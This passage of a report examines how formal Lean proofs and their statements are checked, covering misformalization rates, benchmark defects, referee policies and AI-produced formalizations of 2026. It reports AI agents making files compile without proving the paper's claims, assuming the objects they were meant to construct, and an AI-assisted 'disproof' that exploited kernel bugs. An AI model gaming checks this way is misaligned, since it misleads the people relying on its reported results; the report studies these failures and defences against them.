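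They then had Claude audit each file, followed by a GPT model and then Claude again. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. For another seven papers, they found that the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. They found no mathematically significant problems in the other 32. The team checked the findings and fixed everything before releasing the dataset.

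22% of these statements were wrong after experts had carefully written and reviewed them. The statements were also easier than average, since 36 of the 50 needed only definitions already in Mathlib. This is good evidence that attentive reviewers can miss misformalizations.

The count doesn't show what share of errors human review catches, because that also depends on how many the manual review had already fixed. The review caught half of the errors if it had fixed 11, and 80% if it had fixed 44, which is the figure for a successful shift in the earlier model. The count also doesn't separate serious mistakes from small ones.

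The seven slips in the papers show why fidelity means agreement with what people intended rather than what they printed. One theorem bounds an always-positive quantity from above by a product that includes log ℓ. When ℓ = 1, the product is zero and the bound fails. Specialists assume that ℓ is at least 2 without being told, but a Lean statement that copied the printed text would include ℓ = 1 and so be false.

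Other gaps are harder to fill because, as Browning and colleagues found, authors in some fields rely on conventions they never state. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can mean several things, and authors don't always specify which. A reviewer who compares the Lean code with the paper line by line can't tell which meaning is intended without knowing the field or asking the authors.

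By October 2, 2026, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, and nobody had found another misformalization. The proofs show that those 40 statements are true, which rules out slips like the missing condition on ℓ, but the statements could still be too weak.

### Why fixes are not an error rate

For comparison, Browning and colleagues cite Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open and solved problems in Lean. On October 2 it held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. The ratio of fixes to statements, 14%, isn't an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes, one fix to a shared definition may repair several statements, and undiscovered errors aren't counted. The ratio also rises when people check more carefully, so a neglected collection with just as many errors would have a lower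 ratio.

The project's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), reports different totals of 7,559 statements and 291 fixed misformalizations. The statement total includes 2,752 sanity checks and basic facts about definitions, which the project's website hides by default. Without them, the total is 4,807, still more than 3,604, perhaps because the collection had grown. Growth can't explain the lower count of fixes, so the two papers must either use different counting rules or take their counts from different dates.

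A random-sample audit by Firsching and colleagues is more informative. They drew 100 statements from everything except the open problems and found 14 unfaithful, which they call a lower bound. Reviewers who know both Lean and the subject must approve every contribution to the project, so human review missed these errors too. The error rate was probably higher among research results, because 43 of the sampled statements were sanity checks or basic facts, which are presumably easier to get right.

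Only three of these 14 errors could give a reader false confidence, because they weakened the claim. Four others made the statement unprovable, so it could never have received a certificate. The remaining seven changed the meaning slightly but left a valid problem that was at least as hard. An error rate among unproved statements therefore overstates the danger in certified ones.

The 291 fixed cases show what kind of knowledge a reviewer needs.

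| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean code misrepresents the source | 140 | A hypothesis in the text is missing from the code |
| The writer overlooked how Lean represents numbers, types or operations | 103 | A definition requires every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the endless zeros after its last term |
| The source leaves a convention unstated | 23 | A question is meant only for sufficiently large numbers |
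| The source misquotes an earlier one | 15 | A later paper drops "at most" from a condition |
| The writer made a syntax error | 9 | A misplaced bracket changes what a limit applies to |
| The source's mathematics is wrong | 1 | A missing upper bound makes an Erdős problem trivial |

About 87% of the cases arose in translation rather than in the source. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean could easily miss the 112 cases that depend on its conventions or syntax, and a Lean expert who reads only the code would miss the omitted hypotheses.

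### Defects in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five datasets that AI developers commonly use to score their provers. They wrote programs that look for typical faults and ran them on 13 versions of the datasets, with 10,318 statements in all. The programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 of them pointed to real defects.

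Neither number is an error rate, because many of the versions are copies of one another, a statement can set off several warnings, and most warnings flag only potential problems. Half of the 398 proven defects arise because one dataset states its problems as axioms, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort the faults by cause. The largest group is failures of fidelity, in which a statement may omit a condition, drop part of the question (such as "determine when equality holds"), or use the wrong kind of number or the wrong library concept. Lean's arithmetic can cause further faults because every operation returns a value. For natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, and for real numbers 2/0 and √−1 are both 0. Other faults come from scoring programs that accept improper proofs, or from maintenance, such as when only some copies of a dataset are corrected.

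One example is a competition problem about an infinite word made of the letters a and b. The word has minimal period N, meaning that shifting it by N letters leaves it unchanged and no smaller shift does. The Lean version stated the second condition as "for every natural number N′ less than N, shifting the word by N′ changes it". But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and shifting a word by 0 letters never changes it. No word can meet the condition, so the theorem is vacuously true, and a prover can certify it in a few lines without establishing anything about words. Requiring N′ to be positive fixes the statement. A test like the vacuity detection that chip engineers use would have caught the error.

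Repairing one fault in a formal statement can leave another in place. One problem asks for a proof that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 distinct midpoints between pairs. The first Lean version was false because it let all the points coincide, which leaves a single midpoint. It also counted each point as the midpoint of itself and itself. Only requiring the points to be distinct would have made the statement true but slightly too easy, because the extra midpoints raise the minimum to 1,993. The maintainers fixed both faults.

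Programs like these find only a small share of the defects. In the original version of ProofNet, a dataset of undergraduate textbook problems, they proved five defects among 371 statements. *Ground False*, which combined provability checks with an AI judge and human review, found that 204 of 367 statements from the same dataset (56%) were unfaithful, including 104 that were false.

The numbers so far measure different things.

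| Figure | What it counts | Does it give an error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 50, Browning and colleagues | Theorems with a mistake after expert review | Yes, for fairly easy statements |
| 511 against 3,604, Browning and colleagues | Repairs over the life of a collection | No |
| 14 of 100, Firsching and colleagues | Unfaithful statements in a random sample | Yes, as a minimum |
| 398 among 10,318, Ammanamanchi and colleagues | Defects that a program could prove, with duplicates | No |
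| 204 of 367, *Ground False* | Unfaithful statements in one dataset | Yes, for that dataset |

The benchmarks also look more neglected than the *Annals* dataset. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) notes that errors in miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems, took four years to be found, and suggests that few people were checking the statements. It isn't clear that checking declined, though, since nobody has shown that people checked these statements more carefully before provers started producing certificates for them.

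AI reviewers could take over some of this work, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to dismiss about three false alarms for each real error. The newer models in the *Annals* audit were clearly useful, but without a count of their false alarms, it's hard to say how much checking they left for people.

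### What OpenAI's 722 papers certify

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its 722 papers on October 6, 2026. The papers contain finished results with proofs, so a reader might expect the Lean code to certify each paper's stated results.

In the November post on Xena, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement.

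OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. These cases aren't misformalizations in the usual sense, since the Lean statement may accurately express the corollary. The comparator tool wouldn't flag them, because its target file also states the corollary.

Buzzard's figure of 45% for papers with some Lean code comes to about 325 papers, more than the 290 theorems. The two counts may not conflict, because a paper can include code for an intermediate result but nothing that Buzzard would count as its theorem. A paper-by-paper count of OpenAI's public repository would settle this. Removing the 38 from the 290 leaves about 252 theorems, or 35% of the release if each theorem belongs to a different paper. In that case, someone who assumes that Lean has checked the main result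 of every paper with Lean code is wrong about some 70 papers.

Even 252 is a count of candidates. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run basic tests on many of the papers, such as comparing the Lean statement with the paper, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Spotting that a corollary has replaced a conjecture takes some knowledge of Lean but no great insight, so the tests remain undone more because of a shortage of attention than because experts can't do them. Three papers in the release, none with Lean code, have already been withdrawn because of a sign error.

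### Thousands of lines of definitions

After finding the right theorem in the code, a reviewer still has to check the definitions it uses, and recent mathematics often needs new ones. Browning and colleagues considered 207 papers and judged that Mathlib already had every definition needed for the main result in only 40 of them. For another 30, they thought writing the missing definitions would be a major research project.

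The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines. The theorem's statement takes only a few lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

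This is understandable given how long the statement is. Referees usually spend about ten hours on a whole paper. To read the statement alone in that time, a referee would have to read nine lines a minute. The proposed 10,000-line statement of the Hodge conjecture would require about 17 lines a minute.

Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. This is reasonable, because if the code defined the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. But the argument doesn't cover definitions that are too broad. In the worst case, every finite simple group would fit a single entry on the list, and completeness would be trivial to prove. Extra theorems could guard against this, for instance by showing that each sporadic group in the code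 has the expected size. The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so its 10,000 lines lack even the support that a proof would give.

Authors can make a formal statement easier to audit by keeping new definitions out of it. One user in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive argues for challenge files that import only Mathlib, because they give everyone a clear target. This works for the Riemann Hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, but not in the many fields whose basic concepts Mathlib still lacks.

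### Test lemmas and attempted disproofs

A test lemma is a small theorem that should hold if a definition is right. The faulty definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients would have failed such a test. The polynomial x + 1 should qualify, but that definition excludes it because its coefficient of x² is 0. Firsching and colleagues ask contributors to supply tests with every new definition. Their collection has 2,144 test statements, and 98% of them have proofs.

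These tests suit a tired reviewer, who can read "x + 1 has odd coefficients" in a few seconds and leave the kernel to check the proof. But someone has to think of the right case, and a person who forgot that natural numbers include 0 when writing a definition may forget it again when writing the tests.

Trying to disprove a formal statement requires less foresight. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and when the maintainers inspect the results, they mostly find statements that were formalized incorrectly. They therefore treat any proof of an open conjecture as a reason to reread the statement. This brings back the suspicion a human reader would have of a surprisingly easy proof.

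Erdős Problem 124 is the best-known example, though accounts of it differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the AI system Aristotle solved a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed this until it found a trivial proof. Firsching and colleagues say that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof didn't need it. Both accounts may be right, since the informal problem could also have been weaker than Erdős intended.

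In their audit, Browning and colleagues instructed AI models to test special cases and to look for a short proof or disproof, either of which would suggest a misformalization. The models found 11 faulty formalizations that human reviewers had missed. Nobody compared these instructions with a plain request to read the code, so it's unclear how much the attempted proofs contributed.

Reviewers can catch a formal statement that is too strong when it is disproved, and one that is much too weak when its proof is suspiciously easy. But they have to compare the formal version with the source to find a statement that is true and difficult but differs from what the source says, such as the corollary given in place of Lech's conjecture or the seven slightly altered statements in the random sample.

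### Reading the statement beside its source

Several projects try to make that comparison easier. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a system for formalizing papers in economics and computation. The Lean code for one paper can exceed 100,000 lines, so the system puts the paper's own definitions and theorem statements into a short separate file without proofs. A dashboard helps people check these translations and records which ones they have approved, and an AI judge checks them too. If many people used the dashboard, its records could help show whether reviewers were shifting their effort to checking the statements.

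Garg acknowledges two weaknesses in the system. No person has validated its shared library, so a reviewer can approve a theorem about auctions without knowing whether the library's definition of an auction is right. Garg also wants researchers to use the system without knowing Lean, but checking a translation still requires someone who knows it. The person who best understands the intended theorem may therefore be unable to read the formal version.

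One remedy is to translate the Lean statement back into ordinary prose. This worked fairly well for the LeanSide students, who were checking their own proofs, so a paper's author may be better suited to do it than a referee.

Translating the Lean back into English would still miss many of the errors described here. The faulty polynomial definition translates back as "every coefficient is odd", which is what its writer meant. The faulty condition on the repeating word translates back as "no smaller number is a period", which also sounds right. In both cases the English seems to match the Lean, and the meanings differ only because of how Lean treats zeros. That kind of error accounts for about a third of the fixes in Formal Conjectures. Test lemmas can catch it, so using both methods works better than using either alone.

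### Fixing the statement before the proof

When AI agents write both statements and proofs, a statement can change while they work on its proof. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this statement drift in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about what someone can verify by questioning two separated parties who share quantum entanglement. The team formalized one of its main components in 63 days, and AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean.

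The agents found several ways to make a file compile without proving the paper's claims. One result in the paper equates a sum over the edges of a graph with a matrix expression. The agents defined the sum as that expression, so the equality held by definition. Another lemma was supposed to construct an object with particular properties, but the agents' version assumed that the object existed. In a third case, the object had to be close to a given measurement, but the formal statement allowed a trivial object unrelated to it.

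The usual measure of progress, the number of `sorry` placeholders, did not reflect any of this. On April 29, 2026, 114 of the 283 statements that the team was tracking were still unsettled, but the work looked nearly finished because the code contained only one explicit `sorry`, in the main theorem. Restoring the intended statements reopened proofs and raised the number to ten before the last `sorry` was removed on May 23.

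The team responded with repeated comparisons of the code against the paper and with software that flags a theorem whose assumptions repeat its conclusion. It also prevented agents from changing the instructions used to review their own work. When the code and the paper disagreed, people decided which to correct. Twenty-five notes record such disagreements, and two conditions in the published theorem needed repair. Finally, one of the original paper's authors audited the main statements and, with the team, checked every definition behind them down to Lean's basic concepts, a kind of review that nobody is known to have done for the sporadic groups.

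Over half of the 21,651 review comments in the project's records concern the mathematics or its agreement with the paper. The total includes comments by both people and AI reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how people spent their time or whether their effort shifted.

The group that formalized the Poincaré conjecture settled its statements earlier. The conjecture is that any closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is equivalent to a sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it in the early 2000s. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts. In the first, begun in May 2026, people reviewed the Lean code after the agents had written it. The attempt produced about 500,000 lines, but progress was slow and the quality disappointing.

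In September the group started again with about 90 milestones, which were intermediate theorems spread across the proof. An AI model drafted each Lean statement, and mathematicians reviewed it before or during the work on its proof. They first compared the statement with the mathematical sources and with the later steps that would rely on it. Then they looked for unintended assumptions in the version that Lean produces after filling in everything the code leaves implicit. Agents couldn't change an agreed statement. If they ran into a problem with one, the mathematicians decided what to do.

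The review caught faults. One milestone compared two loops using a ring-shaped surface between them, but its assumptions didn't guarantee that such a surface existed. The reviewers added the missing assumption, so later steps had to supply the surface.

The main phase took slightly more than two weeks and produced 3.2 million lines. The group reports that the milestones coincided with faster progress and clearer diagnosis of failures, but doesn't claim to have isolated their effect. The second attempt also benefited from months of preparation, including a detailed plan of the proof. Faster progress doesn't show that the formal statements were faithful to the intended mathematics, and there is no count of the faulty statements that reviewers missed in each attempt. Still, reviewers can feasibly read 90 statements but not millions of lines.

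Other projects check much less. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier efforts in which agents formalized whole textbooks and the developers measured success only by whether the kernel accepted the result.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also settles the main statements before large-scale proving begins, but it uses an AI reviewer to check them. The reviewer can report problems but can't edit the code. The system formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers, though the reviewer's approval of a statement is still one AI system's judgment of another's translation.

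They check first because a mistake in a target theorem wastes all the work that follows. The people running a project therefore have a selfish motive to read the statement carefully, which a referee who receives the finished certificate doesn't have. Checking first also provides some of the independence that De Millo and colleagues wanted in 1979, because nobody can quietly adjust an agreed statement to suit the proof.

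## What mathematics journals ask of referees when a proof is formalized

A team that formalizes its own theorem can settle the statement before anyone works on the proof, but a journal referee usually receives the paper, the formal statement and the finished proof together. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Referees spent years on its conventional proof, and at least one later examined the formal proof.

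### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of text with huge computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review continued until the referees were exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared almost eight years after submission.

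*Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) reports that the referees had found no error after five years but would only say they were "99% certain". Adams calls this most unusual because referees normally have to be 100% certain. Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that few referees check any long proof thoroughly enough to be completely certain of it, so the panel may have been unusual mainly in admitting its doubt. *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) quotes Henry Cohn, an editor at the journal that later published the formal proof, as saying that the referees lacked the time and energy to verify everything.

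Hales started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, partly out of frustration and "in an effort to bypass the referees". An international team finished it in 2014, after about 20 person-years of work and half a million lines of code.

*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the project's official account, reports that the project corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the original text. The referees had checked many specific claims in detail and found them essentially correct every time, so this error shows the limits of checking a sample.

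Flyspeck certified the theorem and a new proof of it, not the proof that the referees had read. Hales rewrote the original for formalization, dividing up space differently and using a different set of inequalities for the computer to check. Hales and colleagues therefore don't claim that the original proof is free of errors.

### What Flyspeck's readers still had to check

The formal statement doesn't mention density. It represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set V of their centers, any two of which must be at least 2 apart. It then says that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

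number of centers within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A reader has to work out why this is Kepler's claim. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the number of centers divided by r³ is the share of the container that the balls fill, apart from an effect at the edge. Dividing the right-hand side by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r shrinks to zero and leaves π/√18, or about 74%, which is the density of the grocer's pyramid.

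The statement fixes c first and then lets r grow, and that order matters. If the wording let c depend on r, the statement would be trivially true, since one could pick an enormous c for each r. A hurried reader could easily miss that change, and a kernel would accept the proof.

Hales's team made the reader's job easier by keeping the mathematical theory of volume out of the statement and giving each lemma a seven-letter code that appears in both the accompanying book and the formal proof. It also proved basic facts about the definitions, for example that squaring the formal square root of a non-negative number gives that number back. The Formal Conjectures project now asks for test lemmas of this kind.

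The team wrote most of the proof of the Kepler conjecture in one proof assistant, HOL Light, but used another, Isabelle, to show that a list of possible counterexamples was complete. Someone then translated the Isabelle statement into HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof assumes it. Hales calls this translation the "weakest link" in the project. If it contained a mistake, both proofs could be valid without together proving the conjecture.

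Hales and colleagues write that a proof assistant largely removes mathematical referees from verification. They think only a small part of an audit needs specialized mathematical knowledge, and that any trained user of the two proof assistants could do the rest. On this view, a journal needs a different mix of reviewers, including someone who would not have qualified to referee the original paper.

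Hales reports that an anonymous referee of the formal proof checked all parts of the verification, including the calculations that take about 5,000 processor-hours. He doesn't say whether the referee also compared the hand translation with the original or studied the definitions. The publisher was less cautious than the authors. Cambridge University Press's *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* says the paper "completely resolves" whether the proof is valid and doesn't mention the translation.

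### Auditing a finished formalization

By 2016 mathematicians had formalized three famous large proofs: the four colour theorem, the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups, and the Kepler conjecture. Mark Adams, who had worked on Flyspeck, the Kepler project, writes that these formalizations had received "little, if any, independent scrutiny", that there was no accepted process for checking them, and that few people seemed concerned.

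If Adams is right, the first decade of major certificates produced no recorded shift in review. The lack of auditing isn't clearly a lapse either, because most people never had a habit of auditing formal proofs. Adams offers no survey to support his claim, and he worked for a company that made auditing tools, which gave him a reason to stress the need for them.

He lists six reasons to doubt a finished formalization:

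- The files may not reproduce the claimed theorem.
- The formal statement may be wrong.
- An added axiom may contradict the others.
- The proof assistant may accept invalid steps.
- The screen may display a formula misleadingly.
- Parts proved separately may not fit together.

Rerunning the proof mainly addresses the first of these. The anonymous referee's 5,000-hour calculation could therefore succeed while most of the list remained unexamined.

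The fifth reason affects even people who read the statement carefully. HOL Light writes "for all" as `!` and "there exists" as `?`, and it lets users give a variable almost any name. Adams named a variable `!y. y` and proved the trivial fact that something equals it. HOL Light displayed the result as `?x. !y. y = x`, which appears to mean that everything is equal to one thing.

As a puzzle for his readers, Adams also took a real Flyspeck lemma about angles, changed a square to a fourth power so that it became false, and got HOL Light to accept it. He used a function called `eval`, which is defined in the project's start-up files and can create a theorem without going through the kernel. The same name is used for unrelated things in more than 30 other places in the project. Adams doubts that a manager or auditor would spot the trick in a 5,000-line file.

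His proposed audit avoids reading those files. The auditor reruns the project, exports every logical step to a more trustworthy proof assistant, and then reads the resulting display settings, axioms, final theorem and underlying definitions in that system. The doctored lemma would fail during export. This saves human attention for the statement, as a shift in reviewers' attention requires.

Adams tried the process on the main text of the Flyspeck proof. The original files ran in about three and a half hours, exporting took about seven, and importing into the second system took another six. The second system showed the same theorem and no added axioms. Adams then explained why the statement matches Kepler's and checked the definition of a packing, but left the definitions of distance, balls and counting for a full audit. He acknowledged that the audit wasn't independent because he had worked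 on Flyspeck.

His idea has since spread to Lean, whose comparator tool automates much of it. Still, Chow (2025) asked in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a Lean forum discussion, whether Lean could export a proof for a separate program to check, and where to find step-by-step instructions. This is only one person's question, but it suggests that a mathematician who wanted to audit a proof might not have known how to begin.

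### Bauer's rules for referees

In 2013, after reviewing a paper with formal proofs, Andrej Bauer published rules for reviewers in *How to review formalized mathematics*, a post on the blog Mathematics and Computation. He worried that everyone involved found the code easy to ignore, with editors concentrating on the paper, reviewers trusting the authors and the proof assistant, and authors tempted to keep quiet about the code's "dirty little secrets".

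Bauer's starting point is that the code contains proofs and is therefore part of the paper. The referee should review the written part by the usual standards and then:

- compile the code
- check every definition
- match each theorem in the paper to one in the code
- look for unfinished proofs and unstated hypotheses
- judge the quality of the code

Authors must say which part of the code corresponds to which part of the paper, and a referee who can't easily work this out may reject the submission. Authors should also include the code with the submission, because downloading it from the author's website may reveal the referee's identity.

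If no referee knows both the mathematics and the proof assistant, the editor can appoint two. But Bauer calls it a very bad idea for them to work separately. One could approve the theorems in the paper and the other could confirm that the code compiles, without either noticing that the theorems in the code differ from those in the paper.

The most useful rule for detecting a lapse is that editors should require referees to state exactly what they checked. A referee who must write "I compared Theorem 3 with the code" will find it harder to skip that step than one who only has to recommend acceptance. These statements would also provide the evidence on referees that is now missing.

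Bauer expected all this to take less time than refereeing an ordinary proof, since referees "automatically" check definitions and theorems when they read informal mathematics. That may be too optimistic for referees who no longer read the proof, since reading it helps them check the definitions.

The first comment under the post praises the idea but guarantees that nobody will work this way. Another commenter, Vilhelm Sjöberg, says that at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, authors usually put their proofs in separate technical reports that reviewers didn't have to read. Several computer scientists had told him that they often lacked the time to check proofs and took the theorems on faith. These anecdotes are from 2013 and concern paper proofs as well as formal ones, so they describe how little reviewers already checked rather than a decline caused by certificates.

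### A journal for formalized mathematics

Formalized mathematics now has a dedicated journal, the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, which published its first issue in July 2025, according to CNRS, the French national research organization. The journal's *Aims and scope* defines proof auditing as checking that formal statements correspond to their informal counterparts, and calls it a difficult and "inherently human part" of reviewing. This is the clearest example of a journal making this check part of the referee's job.

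Annals of Formalized Mathematics' *Instructions for authors* requires authors to link at least their main results to specific code and to discuss how the two correspond. The editors expect reviewers to look at the code alongside the paper. One paper in OpenAI's release announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A paper like that could not meet the linking requirement, because no code corresponds to its main theorem.

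The journal is less demanding than Bauer in two respects. Its aims and author instructions don't mention compiling the code, and authors can refer to a public repository instead of enclosing the files. After acceptance, the journal invites them to supply a permanent identifier for the code. If they haven't fixed a version before then, the code could change after the referee has looked at it.

It also expects a paper to contain new mathematics or new insight into proof assistants. A formalization of a known result that offers neither is out of scope, whether people or AI systems wrote it. A certificate gets a paper considered, but referees may still judge how general the work is, how well it fits existing libraries and whether others can use it. The manuscript itself must have human authors, who must disclose any AI tools they used for the text or the code.

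Conferences divide the work differently. The *Call For Papers* for ITP 2026, the main conference on interactive theorem proving, invites original research, so somebody must still judge novelty. For the code, Proof Artifacts' *Guidelines for Submission and Reviewing* recommends that authors document a formal proof well enough for a reviewer to assess it within one day. A day is more than enough for a short statement built on a familiar library but far too little for thousands of lines of new definitions. Bauer's objection also applies to a separate assessment of the code unless one person compares the code with the paper.

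### General journals and learned societies

Several general policies were written when "computer-assisted" mostly meant that an ordinary program had done a long calculation. The Annals of Mathematics issued a statement on such proofs when it published the Kepler proof, and the statement appears on the journal's *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against problems such as rounding errors.

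The London Mathematical Society's journals require authors to make their code available and clear enough for an interested person to confirm that it does essentially what they say, though reviewers may not verify every line. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) recommends giving enough detail for experts to validate a proof and leaves each research community to set its own standards.

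These rules fit formal proofs poorly. They advise referees to look for rounding errors, which the kernel has already excluded from a formal proof. Flyspeck's calculations, for example, used exact logical rules instead of the processor's own arithmetic. The greater danger is that the code proves a different theorem from the one claimed, and a referee could follow the advice without ever checking for that.

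The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that AI can produce formalizations that look right but mistranslate ordinary concepts into code. A working group convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology published the declaration in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it.

The declaration recommends that authors supply formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate" to make refereeing easier. Authors alone remain responsible for correctness, even when they use automated tools. Mathematical organizations might also require human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification in suitable cases, or an outside review before submission. The declaration insists on publication in peer-reviewed outlets, which blog posts and press releases can't replace.

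Journals can ignore all of this advice. The declaration also doesn't specify who should compare a formal statement with the theorem in the paper. Making authors responsible helps only if they can do the comparison themselves, and an author who let an AI system write the Lean code may not be able to read it.

The table compares four sets of rules, using the five review tasks from the start of this report.

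| Task | Bauer's rules | Adams's audit | *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* | Leiden Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences | Referee compiles the code | Auditor reruns the proof and exports it to a second system | Authors are responsible | Authors are responsible, and organizations may require formal verification |
| Fidelity | Referee compares all definitions and theorems | Auditor reads the final theorem and its definitions | Referee checks, using links from the authors | Authors are responsible, with no specific task for referees |
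| Assumptions and trusted base | Referee looks for unfinished proofs and unstated hypotheses | Auditor checks axioms and display settings | No specific task | No specific task |
| Novelty and significance | Referee judges as usual | Not covered | Referee judges novelty, insight and relevance | Peer review |
| Understanding and reuse | Referee judges the paper and the quality of the code | Not covered | Referee considers documentation and fit with libraries | Organizations may require human explanations |

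Bauer's rules from 2013 are still the only ones in the table that give referees all five tasks. The two later documents for journals and societies cover authorship and disclosure in more detail, but offer less guidance on what a referee should open and read.

### What referees are known to have done

The rules would change what referees check if referees followed them, but there is very little evidence about whether they do. The Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle proofs, encourages authors to cite its entries because machine checking makes it easier for referees to check theorems. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how referees use the time they save.

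Publication times don't reveal much about refereeing either. The official Flyspeck paper appeared as a preprint in January 2015 and in a journal in 2017. Two years is much shorter than the original proof's eight, but still long for a result a computer had already checked. The referees may have spent that time studying the definitions, or the paper may have sat in a queue.

Fukui submitted his claimed proof about magic squares to a number theory journal in 2026, and the journal returned it without a full review. In a short note, a reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to look for it. The reviewer advised him to formalize the argument with AI coding agents and make the formal proof public before submitting it anywhere.

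This was sensible advice, and it led Fukui to find the gap in his argument. But it moved the work from the referee to the author, who had never written any Lean and spent months on it. The reviewer was forecasting from earlier failures and did not read the proof carefully, so there was no careful reading for a certificate to redirect. If journals adopt this approach, they will have to decide what to do when an author returns with a finished certificate. Someone would still have to confirm that it proves the theorem in the paper without extra hypotheses.

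Some authors now check the formalization themselves before they submit. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who describes himself as probably the worst student in his Lean course, writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI models had formalized his papers correctly. He says that more than a dozen people in his research community have verified their papers in Lean since the spring.

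This is encouraging, because authors know what their theorems are supposed to mean and ten hours is not much time. But it is a self-report, and participants in the experiments on reading specifications were often confident when they were wrong. A referee who hears that an author has checked the formalization might reasonably concentrate on other things, or might assume that nothing is left to check.

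Nobody appears to have published a collection of referee reports on formalized papers, or a survey of how long referees spend on the code. Greiffenhagen's study of ordinary reports shows that such research is possible. The *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* would be a good place to start, because its referees are explicitly required to check fidelity. But its reports alone couldn't show whether formalization changes what referees check, since the journal has never published papers without formal proofs. A general journal that receives papers with and without formal proofs could compare how often referees question a definition or a missing hypothesis in each group.

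## How the large AI proofs of 2026 were checked and accepted

Referee reports are usually confidential, but people checked the largest AI proofs of 2026 mostly in public, on blogs, in code repositories and in preprints. These records show who ran each check and, in some cases, what nobody looked at. The first describes a failure in checking the inferences, which is the one job a certificate is supposed to do.

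### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

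De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs, Lean's official kernel and Nanoda, had unrelated bugs. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed by then, so an up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design, so running three kernels doesn't always provide three independent checks.

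Someone exposed the error in three days, but this was a surprising claim about a famous problem. A false proof of an obscure lemma might have lasted much longer. Kumar thinks both programs accepted the disproof by coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. An AI system that searches for anything a checker will accept may find a fault in the checker instead of a proof.

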